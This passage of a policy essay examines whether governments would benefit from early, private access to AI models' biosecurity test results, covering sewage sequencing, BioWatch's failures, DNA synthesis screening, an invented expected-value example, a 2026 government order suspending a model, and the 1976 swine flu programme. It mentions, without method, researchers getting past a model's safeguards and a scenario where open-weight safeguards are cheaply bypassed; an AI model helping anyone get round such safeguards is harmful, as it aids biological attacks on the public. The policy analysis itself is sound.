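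The United States may be able to add untargeted sequencing without building another network. IFP points out that federal programmes already collect swabs, sewage and patient samples that test negative for known pathogens. It says the main obstacles are getting access to those samples and securing steady funding.

Similarly, *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), a report from Harvard's Belfer Center, treats COVID-19 as a stress test that existing detection systems failed. Its chapter on detection proposes a nationwide monitoring system with legal requirements for how much of the country it covers and how quickly it detects a threat. The health department would get a dedicated biosecurity team with flexible contracting powers to test new technology, and the government would sign long-term agreements with sequencing companies.

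Their most useful proposal for lead time is probably a Biological Early Warning Trust Fund. It would provide money for several years at a time and automatically release more in an emergency, which could avoid months of waiting for Congress. Lawmakers would have to decide whether a warning about an AI model counts as an emergency if no one has fallen ill yet.

### BioWatch

Fear of attack after the anthrax letters of 2001 led the US Department of Homeland Security to set up BioWatch, a detection network of air samplers in about 30 large urban areas. Staff collect the samples daily and take them to local laboratories. Confirming a pathogen can take 12 to 36 hours, according to GAO's *Biosurveillance* (2012).

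The department wanted a third generation of the system, Gen-3, that would analyse air automatically and give results in under six hours. It would have cost $5.8 billion through 2028. The Los Angeles Times (2012) reports GAO's finding that officials had chosen the technology by early 2008, before defining its purpose. The department cancelled Gen-3 in April 2014 because it concluded that the system's advantages didn't justify the cost.

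The system already in use had problems too, producing 149 mistaken detections from 2003 to 2014, about one a month, according to HSToday. A false alarm can close an airport or lead people to take medicine they don't need. GAO's *Biosurveillance* (2015) advised the department not to upgrade BioWatch until it had established what the existing system could do.

A second upgrade programme ended in 2018 because it offered no cost-effective improvement. The department then planned a full replacement, Biological Detection for the 21st Century. In May 2021, 13 years after officials settled on Gen-3, GAO's *Biodefense* found that its technologies were still at an early stage. A bipartisan commission later called BioWatch a failure and said the attempts to replace it had failed or were failing, according to Defense Daily's *Back To The Drawing Board For U.S. Bio-Threat Detection, Commission Recommends*.

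A few months' notice would have made no difference. The department knew the threat and had money, but it chose a technology before working out what it needed. An alarming briefing about an AI model could push officials into the same mistake. Sewage sequencing is in a better position because researchers have started to measure its sensitivity and can expand it one site at a time. It will still produce false alarms, and if there are too many, the local officials who have to act on its results may stop trusting it.

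### What would a warning about AI change?

A warning based on a test of an AI model would rarely help officials decide where to sample, because the test doesn't point to a location. The National Academies, which advise the American government on science, expect events such as an outbreak in another region or a case in a clinic to trigger surveillance for emerging threats (*Increasing the Utility of Wastewater-based Disease Surveillance for Public Health Action*, 2024). Both of those events have a location. After a warning about an AI model, planners would probably choose large cities and international airports, as they would for a natural outbreak.

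Advance warning of a model's capabilities could do more to change what laboratories look for. If testers found that a model mainly helped with known pathogens, health agencies could add PCR tests or panel probes for the most worrying ones. If it mainly helped people design new pathogens, untargeted sequencing would be the better investment. But general-purpose models may help with both, and an agency that bought only targeted tests after a vague warning could be less prepared for new pathogens.

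A warning would mostly affect how much officials spend and when. The CDC increases its airport testing for events such as the World Cup and the Olympics, and it could do the same when a model with worrying biological abilities is released. Unlike these events, an open-weight model stays available indefinitely, so a temporary increase would make sense only while officials were building something permanent.

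Early notice would seldom decide whether these changes were ready in time. Alerts, new PCR tests and extra samples at existing sites are quick enough to complete between a model's public release and the arrival of an equally capable open-weight model. A new national network would take too long even with early notice. Notice is most likely to matter for a project of about a year, like mSCAPE. A government might have 10 to 13 months after a model's public release, so two months' notice could determine whether such a project was finished in time.

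Natural outbreaks alone provide a strong case for most of this spending. RAND estimated that the American sewage network could bring a net benefit of nearly $1,500 per person in the first year of another pandemic on the scale of COVID-19. The network's $125 million budget is about 37 cents per American. If RAND is right, the network would pay for itself even if the chance of such a pandemic were one in 4,000 each year, before counting its value against measles, polio or bird flu.

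The estimate is for a network that mostly looks for known pathogens, so it doesn't justify every addition. Very deep untargeted sequencing costs much more, and its extra benefit comes mainly from finding new pathogens. These also arise naturally, but a higher risk of engineered ones strengthens the case for this kind of sequencing in particular.

However, a good case has not been enough to secure steady funding. If a private briefing persuaded the White House to drop the proposed $100 million cut, it would probably do more for early detection than any change in where laboratories sample. The money would help immediately because it would keep existing sites open.

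## Is private knowledge needed when the trend is public?

A serious objection to the case for early access is that governments already have reason to prepare without it. Natural outbreaks alone justify most spending on disease surveillance, and several other defences would be useful whether or not AI makes attacks easier. Developers have also said publicly since 2023 that their models could become dangerous in biology, so a government that waits for a confidential test result wastes time it could have spent preparing.

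### The public record

The best-known early warning came from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who testified before a Senate subcommittee on 25 July 2023. *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (Amodei, 2023) describes a six-month study that Anthropic conducted with biosecurity experts. He reported that models could already supply some of the specialist knowledge needed to do harm with biology, though incompletely and unreliably. He saw a substantial risk that, without added safeguards, they would supply the rest within two to three years.

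The forecast rested partly on public trends. Amodei told the senators that the number of chips used to train a model was growing two- to fivefold a year, chips were doubling in speed every one to two years, and algorithms were becoming about twice as efficient each year. Together, those rates imply roughly a 6- to 20-fold increase every year. Senators of both parties expressed alarm, according to Reuters' *US senators express bipartisan alarm about AI, focusing on biological attack* (2023). The Washington Times (2023) reported that Senator Richard Blumenthal thought the worst dangers might arrive in less than two years.

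In 2025 developers began to say the threshold was close. According to OpenAI's *Deep research*, the safety report on a web-research tool launched that February, the tool could already help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. OpenAI expected its models to give novices meaningful help "in the near future". It urged others to prepare too, for example by guarding dangerous materials more closely. In June OpenAI repeated the warning about its coming models and also called for stronger synthesis screening and earlier detection of new pathogens.

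OpenAI first treated a launch as High in biology on 17 July 2025, almost two years after Amodei's testimony. It has since given the same rating to several other models, including GPT-5.5 and the model described in its *GPT-Rosalind-5.5*. A confidential briefing that OpenAI's next model will be rated High would therefore give a government little new information.

On 3 June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter asking Congress to make synthesis screening mandatory. Nobel laureates, national security experts and leaders of American DNA manufacturers also signed, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). Mint names Twist Bioscience and Ansa Biotechnologies among the suppliers that signed. Ben Brooks, another signatory, wrote that the letter had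 brought together "some unusual bedfellows", according to the Berkman Klein Center's *An Open Letter in Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2026). The Foundation for American Innovation and the Institute for Progress, both think tanks, organised the letter.

GEN's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) reproduces the text. The signatories wanted Congress to act in its current session, and they wanted suppliers to keep records of orders so that investigators could trace a threat that got past screening. They called the evidence about present-day threats "genuinely mixed" but the trend "hard to dispute", and wrote that support for screening "does not depend on any particular view of AI".

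That last claim is a little too strong. Screening does nothing against natural outbreaks, and research cited by Mint found that biological agents account for only about 0.02% of recorded terrorist attacks. Without AI, screening would still be a cheap precaution against a rare but very harmful event, though it would be harder to call urgent.

Politicians and former officials have used this public evidence. In a letter to the White House science office on 24 June, Senator Jon Ossoff cited the open letter and warned that some suppliers may not screen their customers thoroughly (Office of Senator Ossoff, 2026). The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, a group of former senior policymakers, held a public meeting on AI and biological threats on 4 June. It then made AI the sixteenth priority in its programme for defensive technology, according to the Atlantic Council's *AI is the next major biodefense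 tech priority* (2026).

Acting on the 2023 warning would have been very valuable. If a government had treated Amodei's testimony as two years' notice, it would have had 34 months to prepare, including the four-month diffusion lag and six months of attacker preparation assumed earlier. The 29-month measure would have been ready five months early, rather than 17 months late as it was with two months' notice. No pre-release test has given a government anything close to two years' notice.

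The public record showed the direction of progress well, but not how dangerous the models had become. In 2023 nobody could be sure that Amodei's extrapolation would hold, and it is still unclear how well it did. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes the company's first High rating as a precaution, and the laboratory trial that ran that summer found no significant benefit for novices.

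### Preparing without waiting for a trigger

The most developed version of the objection came from Harvard's Belfer Center on 18 August 2026. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues propose "deterrence by resilience", which means convincing potential attackers that a biological attack would achieve little because health agencies would find the outbreak early, contain it and help identify who caused it. Governments have traditionally tried to deter such attacks by making them hard to carry out or by threatening to punish the attacker, but both approaches become less reliable as more people gain the ability to attack.

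If this works, preparation reduces both the damage from an attack and the chance that anyone attempts one. It should work best on a state or organised group that weighs costs and benefits. It may not deter someone who would be satisfied with any amount of harm, or who doesn't know how good the defences are. RAND (2026) makes a similar distinction in its own strategy, where cutting off materials and information may stop a lone individual with few resources, while a well-funded group is more likely to respond to higher costs or a greater chance of getting caught.

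Much of the Belfer plan consists of arrangements that governments would make before they knew what the threat was, so officials could start on them without knowing which AI model had crossed which threshold. A National Strategic Bio Readiness Reserve would give the government rapid access to private laboratories, computing power and factories in an emergency. It is modelled on the Civil Reserve Air Fleet, through which American airlines commit aircraft to the military in a crisis. Major hospitals would keep clinical trial teams and contracts ready. Researchers would develop prototype vaccines for the most worrying families of viruses. The government would also turn FELIX, a research programme for detecting signs of genetic engineering, into a permanent service.

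Sherwood-Randall (2026), the report's lead author, made the same case in *AI and the New Age of Bioweapons*, an essay for *Foreign Affairs*. She draws on the H5N1 bird flu outbreak of 2024, when she coordinated the federal response from the White House. The virus spread from poultry to cattle and infected more than 70 people. According to a Russian-language summary, Minval Politika's *ИИ и новая эпоха биологического оружия*, officials had incomplete data and were slow to introduce preventive measures. Mass-producing vaccines would have required more federal money and changes to production lines.

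H5N1 is good evidence that the United States needs better standing defences, but weaker evidence that public knowledge is enough to produce them, since the response was slow even though officials could see the outbreak. A second paper, the Belfer Center's *The Dual-Use Frontier of AI-Enabled Biotechnology*, makes a similar point about COVID-19, for which governments were unprepared despite warnings about pandemics in general and coronaviruses in particular.

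RAND's strategy combines nine measures, including better customer screening, early warning, attribution and rapid outbreak response. Some would take years to build, so the researchers want governments to invest early. Homeland Security News Wire's *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era* quotes them as saying that waiting until the threats are undeniable "will be waiting too long". The researchers designed the strategy to be useful across a range of possible futures, so governments have less need to predict exactly what AI will be able to do.

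The people who make this case still see some use in early knowledge. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues also want Congress to require biosecurity tests before developers deploy high-risk models, and incident reports afterwards. RAND wants companies, agencies and governments to share warning signs. Both groups want governments to build the defences now and keep looking for information that could improve them.

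### What officials could learn only in private

A private result could help with timing. In June 2025, OpenAI warned that its models would soon reach High but gave no exact timeframe, according to Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025). One of its executives said only that some successors to o3 would reach that level. ChatGPT agent came out 29 days after the warning. A government with access to the model could have known which product to watch and roughly when it would arrive.

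This matters little for a permanent measure such as a screening law, which Congress could have begun work on in 2023. It matters more for temporary measures, such as extra human review of DNA orders or more airport testing, which would be too costly to keep up for the full two to three years of Amodei's forecast.

Private evidence might also help an official argue for funding. Many of the public warnings come from companies that sell the models, so a finance ministry could suspect them of exaggerating their products' capabilities. Some security specialists are also sceptical of extreme scenarios. *Possible Is Not Plausible* (Arnold and Mauroni, 2026) challenges the influence of what it calls nightmare scenarios on weapons policy. A result from the government's own testers would be harder to dismiss because they have no product to sell.

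Some evidence suggests that private briefings impress people. Amodei told the Senate that Anthropic had recently briefed American officials and researchers, "all of whom found our results disquieting". The same year, Rocco Casagrande, a former UN weapons inspector, briefed officials next to the White House on AI and pandemics. RAND's *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap* (2026) reports that his demonstration had a powerful effect on them. President Biden issued his order on AI that October, and it led to the first screening conditions on federal research money.

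It is hard to say how much the briefings contributed to that order. Officials heard the private and public warnings within a few months of each other, and Amodei's study concerned then-current models, not one awaiting release. One briefing is described by the company that gave it, and the other by a commentary that uses it to argue for action. These accounts make it plausible that private evidence can prompt officials to act, but they don't show that public evidence would have failed to do so.

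Some information never becomes public. Amodei described his findings to the Senate only "at a very coarse level of detail" and offered senators a private briefing. OpenAI also holds back details that could help someone get around its safeguards. Such details can matter more than the trend. For example, DNA suppliers could not have learned how to fix the flaw that Microsoft's researchers found in screening software by following public progress in protein design.

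The existence of a capability is probably harder to keep secret than its details. When Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview, it announced the model and its hacking skills on the same day, according to *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly* (Herzog, Berke and colleagues, 2026). Important work on biological design also tends to become public. Stanford researchers who had used AI to create new synthetic viruses received wide coverage in August 2026, according to Axios' *A convergence of biological risks* (2026). Outsiders can't count undisclosed capabilities, so it is difficult to know how often a private briefing would reveal something entirely new.

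### What is the information worth?

The remaining reply is that private evidence can justify measures too expensive to take on suspicion. An example with invented numbers shows when this is true.

Suppose a protective measure would prevent 1,000 units of harm if a threat arrives and none if it doesn't. Public evidence puts the probability of the threat at 30%, so the expected benefit is 300 units. Private evidence might raise the probability to 80% and the expected benefit to 800 units.

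| Cost of the measure | Net benefit at 30% | Net benefit at 80% | Does the private evidence change the decision? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 200 | 700 | No, the measure is worth taking anyway |
| 600 | −300 | 200 | Yes |
| 900 | −600 | −100 | No, the measure is too expensive either way |

In general, a measure that costs *C* is worth taking when the probability is higher than *C*/1,000. The alarming result therefore changes the decision only for measures that cost between 300 and 800 units. The critics are right about cheaper measures, which are worth taking even without that result.

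The government should not count on gaining 200 units from a test, because the result can also be reassuring. Suppose the test has a one-in-six chance of raising the probability to 80% and otherwise lowers it to 20%, which averages out to the original 30%. The government takes the 600-unit measure only after the alarming result, so before the test it can expect to gain 200 ÷ 6, or about 33 units. The test is worth nothing for the 100-unit measure, because the expected benefit is 200 units even at 20% and the government would take the measure either way. A test that could lower the probability to 5% could matter for that measure too, because the expected benefit would then be 50 units and the government could save its money.

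The example assumes that the government still has time to act. If the 600-unit measure takes too long to start after the test, the information is worth nothing. But if spending 20 units beforehand on designs, contracts and legal powers would let the government finish in time, that preparation is worth buying, because it costs less than the 33 units it makes available. This is a good argument for arrangements like the Belfer reserve. It also means that a government has to act on public evidence first to make full use of private evidence later.

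In practice, the decision also depends on natural outbreaks and on disagreement about the public evidence. If the 600-unit measure were also expected to prevent 450 units of losses from natural outbreaks, its total expected benefit would be 750 units at a probability of 30% and 650 if a reassuring test result lowered the probability to 20%. Both exceed 600, so the government should take the measure without waiting for the test. A finance ministry that reads the public evidence differently and puts the probability at 5% would reject even the 100-unit measure. A private result that raised its estimate to 30% would change that decision, even though the health department would learn nothing new from it.

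Whether cheap measures require private knowledge therefore depends on what the people who control the money already believe. The critics show that the public evidence should be enough to persuade those people, but not that it has persuaded them.

### Which measures can start now

The real measures are harder to sort than the invented ones because nobody has a reliable figure for the probability of an AI-assisted attack or the harm it would cause. It is still possible to sort the measures reasonably by their other uses and rough costs.

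| Measure | Is public evidence enough? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory synthesis screening with records of orders | Yes | It guards against existing threats, and major suppliers support it |
| Steady funding for sewage monitoring, with some metagenomic sequencing | Yes | It also detects natural outbreaks |
| A basic stock of reusable respirators | Yes | They work against many airborne diseases and cost little per worker |
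| Reserved vaccine-manufacturing capacity | Yes | It can serve many kinds of outbreak |
| Agreed plans for who acts on a warning | Yes | They cost very little |
| A mass order of vaccine against one unusual pathogen | Usually no | It is expensive and may be useless if officials guess wrong |
| Very deep untargeted sequencing at every site | Probably not | It can cost millions of dollars per site each year |
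| Human review of many more DNA orders | Only for a short time | It delays legitimate research |
| An emergency order restricting a particular model | No | It cuts off legitimate users, so officials need evidence about that model |
| Repair of a specific weakness in screening software | No | It is cheap, but someone has to find the weakness first |

The last row doesn't fit the numerical example, where cost decides whether private evidence matters. Software repair needs private evidence because the repair has to be specific, and it remains one of the clearest uses for early access.

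The vaccine order is a much weaker reason for early access, even though it is expensive enough to need better evidence. Current tests seldom identify a pathogen, so a private result might convince a minister that the general threat had risen from 30% to 80% while the probability for any one disease remained far too low to justify the purchase. Intelligence about a particular group's plans could be more useful to a vaccine buyer than another test of the model.

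Some measures belong partly in both groups. A government could buy respirators for hospital staff now and wait for stronger evidence before buying them for every essential worker. Screening can also be too strict. The Belfer Center's second paper warns that excessive regulation could slow American biomedical research, and Sherwood-Randall and colleagues accept that rules have compliance costs. Public evidence justifies checking every customer and order, but it doesn't necessarily justify every check a supplier could make.

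*An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, 2026) points out that safeguards on commercial models don't cover open models, so better safeguards would not remove the need for the measures that can start now. Mandatory screening is the clearest test of whether public evidence is enough to get such measures adopted. Senator Cotton's bill had been before the Senate for four months when the heads of the AI companies signed their letter, and it had still not become law by mid-November.

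## Would a warning reach people who could act on it?

A health agency can't act on a test result it never hears about. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) divides the handling of a threat into three steps. Detection means that officials receive the information. Escalation means that they recognise it is serious and pass it to someone senior. Response means that the government intervenes effectively and in time.

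In one scenario of biological misuse, a company's tests show that its model has dangerous biological abilities, so its engineers add safeguards. Some of its scientists worry that people will find a way around them, but the executives side with more confident colleagues and publish the model's weights. Within a few months someone finds a cheap way past the safeguards, and nobody can recall the copies.

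In this scenario, the government has about 20 scientists studying how AI could help people make weapons of mass destruction. National security officials have had several briefings and take the threat seriously, but they don't know what to do about it. Wasil and colleagues suggest banning such releases or requiring the developer to show that the risk is acceptable. They do not describe how health agencies would protect people once the model was released.

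Detection has improved in some ways since 2024. CAISI now sees some models early under voluntary agreements, and state laws require a few reports. But President Trump revoked the federal order that required developers to report their safety tests, and a careless open-weight developer like the one in the scenario is the least likely to volunteer. Wasil and colleagues also wanted officials to interview employees at the leading companies regularly, perhaps every month, and to staff a hotline for worried insiders. Both measures would help most when a developer's managers play down the risk.

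### From a tester to a health agency

CAISI can pass on what it finds through the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, which it chairs. The taskforce brings together experts from several agencies to test models and assess risks. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) was the only health body among the founding members, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. In March, NIST (2026) again listed the members as CAISI, the NIH, the NSA and the departments responsible for defence, energy and homeland security. By May the taskforce had participants from more than 10 agencies, but NIST does not name the new ones, which could include the CDC or ASPR.

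The NIH's biologists can judge whether a result is alarming, but ASPR manages the stockpile and the CDC runs disease surveillance. Someone at the NIH would have to pass the warning to them, and no public document assigns anyone to do that. According to NIST, one of the taskforce's goals is to send findings to "key partners in the USG national security community". Those partners could include ASPR, but probably not a state health department.

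No published government plan appears to link a test result to a particular biosecurity measure. A classified plan may exist, but it would be little use to the hospitals and DNA suppliers that would have to carry it out.

Passing a warning from one office to the next could easily take longer than the time left before a model's release. SecureBio delivered its preliminary findings on GPT-6.2 Astra 18 days before the model's release. Suppose a government tester had the same findings on the same day, and they took a week to reach the taskforce. If the NIH then took a week to brief the health secretary's office, and that office took another week to instruct ASPR, the instruction would arrive three days after the release.

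A warning about DNA screening may have a shorter route to people who could act on it. CAISI is part of NIST, and under the new screening policy NIST also decides which sequences suppliers must look for. A CAISI tester who found that a model exposed a weakness in screening could tell colleagues in the same agency. The two teams would still need a procedure for sharing such findings, and NIST would need the money to act.

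### How the government acted on Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 the American government showed how quickly it can act on a warning about an AI model. The warning was about hacking, but the episode is the best recent example of escalation and response.

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, using the same underlying model as Mythos 5 but with stronger safeguards for general use. Before the launch, the US government, UK AISI and others had together spent thousands of hours trying to break those safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). None found a method that worked broadly.

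The alarm came from outside this testing. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a way past some of the safeguards and told Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the problem to White House officials during a call about something else. *The week that changed AI* (Nolan, 2026) reports that they encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, which he did that day.

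By the next evening the Commerce Department had barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to either model. Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that the order covered foreign nationals living in the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic could not immediately and reliably check users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone.

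Accounts differ on how much warning Anthropic had. A source familiar with the company told Nolan that the government gave no sign of concern before setting a 90-minute deadline. But NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act*, drawing on reporting by Politico and Reuters, says officials had tried for about 24 hours to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable voluntarily. A senior White House official called the controls "a last resort". The government made its decision through phone calls, and the written order gave no details of the security concern.

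The government lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Anthropic restored Fable the next day. SecureBio notes that the Commerce Department kept the right to reimpose the controls.

Escalation took only about a day, but Jassy runs one of the world's largest companies and was already talking to the White House. A CAISI biologist with a worrying test result would have to start much lower in the hierarchy. The response was also fast, because the measure needed only an order to one company and the government didn't have to buy, build or distribute anything.

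That order restricted the model but did nothing to prepare defences. The published accounts describe negotiations and a new safety classifier, an automated filter that blocks dangerous requests, but mention no new effort to protect computer networks. The order also took a tool away from defenders, since Anthropic had given Mythos 5 only to trusted partners for defensive work. Officials restored access for some of them on 26 June, more than 100 American companies and agencies according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Foreign partners waited longer. The new classifier also blocks a larger number of harmless coding requests, which CyberScoop expects to make Fable less useful for defensive security work.

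It is doubtful whether the threat justified the order. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that less capable models could find the same software flaws. In the one case where Fable had shown how to exploit a flaw, all eight other models Anthropic tested could do the same. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this finding, but if the finding is right, officials acted on a specific and genuine report without first establishing whether the danger was new.

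If a similar order followed a biological warning, the delay would help little unless agencies used it to prepare. Officials would also need a quick way to exempt researchers using the model to design vaccines.

### Specific and vague warnings

Historians and political scientists have studied why governments fail to act on warnings of military and terrorist attacks. In *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962), Roberta Wohlstetter argued that American officials had plenty of relevant information before the Japanese attack of 1941, but that it was mixed with much misleading or irrelevant information, and that the important signals were much easier to recognise afterwards.

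Erik Dahl's *Intelligence and Surprise Attack* (2013) compares failures like Pearl Harbor with cases in which a warning worked. He concludes that broad, long-term warnings rarely prevent an attack, even when correct. The warnings that prevent attacks are precise and reach leaders willing to listen. Before the Battle of Midway in 1942, for instance, American codebreakers worked out the target and the approximate date, and Admiral Chester Nimitz trusted them enough to position his aircraft carriers accordingly.

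A test of an AI model gives the kind of warning that Dahl found least effective. It may show that attacks are getting easier, but it doesn't identify an attacker, place or date. In Dahl's Midway case, Nimitz already had a fleet and had to decide where to send it, whereas a health agency may have to start preparing years before it knows the target. Officials who demand a Midway-style warning before spending money will get it too late for preparations that take years. Dahl's point about willing listeners still applies, and governments can act on it by having testers and health officials work together before there is anything alarming to report.

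### The swine flu programme of 1976

Health officials have also acted quickly on an uncertain warning that turned out to be wrong. In early 1976, flu broke out among soldiers at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, infecting about 200 and killing one or two. Scientists thought the virus was a direct descendant of the one behind the 1918 pandemic, according to *The Swine Flu Episode and the Fog of Epidemics*, a memoir by the then director of the government's infectious disease institute.

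The virologist Edwin Kilbourne learned of the virus on 13 February and produced a fast-growing strain for making vaccine. President Gerald Ford announced on 24 March that the government would try to vaccinate every American. The first injections came on 1 October, about seven and a half months after Kilbourne learned of the virus. By lead time alone, the programme succeeded. A government with 10 to 13 months between a model's release and a possible attack would have been ready.

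The epidemic never came. Kilbourne recalls in *Influenza Pandemics of the 20th Century* that 43 million people were vaccinated and that nobody found a case outside Fort Dix in the following months. The government suspended vaccination after ten weeks because Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis, seemed to be about seven times as common among vaccinated people (*Responding to Vaccine Safety Signals during Pandemic Influenza*). The increase was about one extra case per 100,000 people vaccinated, according to *Vaccine Hesitancy*, a more recent review. For 43 million people, that is roughly 430 cases. The risk would have been easy to accept in a pandemic like that of 1918, but without an epidemic, vaccination had no benefit to offset it.

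The damage went beyond the patients. *The Swine Flu Affair*, a study by Neustadt and Fineberg commissioned by the next health secretary, Joseph Califano, describes delays, legal problems and a steady loss of credibility for health authorities. Within two weeks of taking office, Califano had to decide whether to release flu vaccine that the government had withheld because of the side effect.

Officials could have separated the decision to make the vaccine from the decision to give it to people, by ordering the doses in March, storing them, and beginning injections only if the virus appeared somewhere else. Kilbourne opposed this at the time, and there is a serious argument for his view, because flu can spread faster than health services can vaccinate. But by October the virus had been absent for months, which was good reason to wait. The closing chapter of Neustadt and Fineberg's book, *Reflections*,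 discusses the main recommendation of Congress's auditors, that officials decide in advance when to formally review any programme that starts from very limited evidence.

The officials of 1976 had a real virus, sick soldiers and a plausible link to the worst pandemic of the century, which is better evidence than a model test could provide. A health secretary who ordered mass vaccination because of a model's score would be taking a much bigger risk. Buying respirators or hiring more staff to check DNA orders would risk money and some inconvenience, but would not endanger anyone's health.

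### What could go wrong if governments are told

An attacker could learn from a leaked warning which model is unusually good at biology, and then steal it or try to misuse it. The risk of a leak grows with every official who hears the warning. Acting on a warning can also reveal it, even if nobody leaks it. Anthropic publicly described the technique behind the Fable order on the evening the order arrived, because it had to explain to customers why the model was no longer available. A sudden purchase of one vaccine would similarly show what a government feared.

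Testers can reduce this risk by sharing a finding without the evidence behind it. A stockpile manager needs to know that a model helps trained biologists more than novices, but doesn't need the test questions or the model's answers. Measures that work against any pathogen also reveal less about the threat that prompted them.

Too much secrecy can keep a warning from the people who would have to act on it. Many of them work for DNA suppliers, hospitals and local health departments, and few have security clearances. The Federation of American Scientists points out that outsiders also can't catch mistakes in a classified assessment.

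Officials could often give an instruction without giving the reason for it. NIST could add sequences to its screening list, or the CDC could ask laboratories to look for certain viruses, without mentioning AI. DNA suppliers have already shown that they can handle a confidential warning about the flaw that Microsoft's researchers found. The Federation of American Scientists wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners. If those criteria also covered biology, some suppliers could qualify for early access to a model.

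An intelligence agency that learns what a model can do might use the model offensively as well as defend against it. The NSA, for example, both tests models and carries out espionage. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans countries from developing biological weapons but allows defensive research, and outsiders can find it hard to tell the two apart. Secret access to a powerful biology model could therefore alarm other governments even if it was used only for defense.

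Sending test results to civilian health agencies at the same time would make it harder for a military or intelligence agency to keep them for its own purposes. Written limits on how agencies may use a model and its test results would also help if a congressional committee or an inspector general could check compliance. These measures would not fully reassure a rival government.

In a voluntary system, a developer that expects punishment for a bad result may share less next time. The Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March 2026 after the company sought to keep its models out of autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance, and some observers saw the Fable order as further punishment, according to Kahn. The legal protection that SecureBio proposes would address part of this problem, but developers would also have to trust officials to honour it.

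False alarms are likely, even with good tests, if dangerous models are rare. To use invented figures, if 5 of every 100 models are dangerous, and a test flags 90% of the dangerous ones and 10% of the rest, it will flag an average of 4.5 dangerous models and 9.5 harmless ones per 100. About two-thirds of its alarms will be false.

A second, independent test would rule out many false alarms, but it would use up some of the warning time. Officials can also start with cheap, reversible steps, such as checking stocks or reviewing more DNA orders by hand, and commit large sums only once the warning is confirmed. They should tell the public how uncertain they are, since people are more likely to forgive a precaution than a failed prediction.

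### Deciding in advance

Wasil and colleagues want the government to write preparedness plans that include "triggers", the circumstances in which each plan would take effect. The plans would have flowcharts, contact details and clear instructions for the most important actions. A new office would write the plans, forecast dangerous capabilities and alert the president in an emergency. Agencies would also agree in writing who does what.

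Under one possible biosecurity trigger, the CDC and ASPR would learn within 48 hours if two independent testers found that a model gives substantial help to people with basic training. ASPR would then check its stock of respirators, and large DNA suppliers would send more orders to human reviewers for 90 days. If a trial with real users confirmed the finding, ASPR would exercise an option to buy more respirators. Each step would expire unless officials renewed it, which would build in the review that was missing in 1976.

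No government appears to have published anything like this. Developers have capability thresholds, but these determine a company's safeguards, not a health agency's actions. After the Fable dispute, Anthropic wrote that governments have "no agreed-upon standard for when to act" on a way around a model's safeguards, even when the action is restricting the model. It is drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale would rate a bypass by how much it adds to existing tools, how many harmful tasks it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find. If Anthropic's tests are right, the technique that led to the Fable order would have scored low on the first criterion. The draft is mainly about hacking, but the same criteria would make sense for biology.

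An option to buy would shorten the next stage. The government would pay a manufacturer a fee now for the right to buy a fixed quantity later at an agreed price and speed. The contract has to require the manufacturer to keep stock or spare machinery, because otherwise the government would still have to wait its turn. Britain and the European Union have reserved vaccine capacity in much the same way.

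Officials can also draft rules before they need them. American agencies may skip the usual public consultation when they have good cause, so a finished draft could take effect within days if the courts accepted the reason, though a vague test result might not persuade them. The FDA already reviews data on some unapproved products before an emergency so that it can authorise them faster during one.

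Written plans are not enough. In 1960 the US surgeon general set out a framework for the next flu pandemic that covered surveillance, vaccine production and research. Yet until 1976 officials still mostly waited for a new virus before they planned, according to *Pandemic Influenza Planning, United States, 1978–2008*. Wasil and colleagues therefore recommend regular drills, which show whether the people named in a plan know what to do. Drills have limits too. Crimson Contagion, a federal exercise that simulated a flu pandemic in 2019, exposed confusion over which agency was in charge, and officials had not resolved that confusion when COVID-19 arrived a few months later.

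| Arrangement | Delay it would shorten | Does it exist? |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger linking a model test to a biosecurity measure | Deciding whether and how to act | No published example |
| Common scale for the severity of safeguard bypasses | Deciding whether to restrict a model | In draft, mainly for hacking |
| Reserved vaccine-manufacturing capacity | Waiting for a factory | Yes, in Britain and the European Union |
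| Option to buy respirators after a model test | Negotiating a contract and expanding production | No published example |
| Early FDA review of products for emergencies | Regulatory review | Yes, for some products |
| Screening rules held ready | Drafting and consultation | Partly, in the bills before Congress and NIST's planned list of sequences |
| Government exercise that begins with a model test | Finding the right people and agreeing on roles | No published example |

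An exercise would be the quickest of the missing arrangements to set up, and it could be based on a past release. Organisers could give CAISI staff findings like those SecureBio delivered on GPT-6.2 Astra, allow the same 18 days before a simulated launch, and record when ASPR, the CDC and the main DNA suppliers first learned of the findings.
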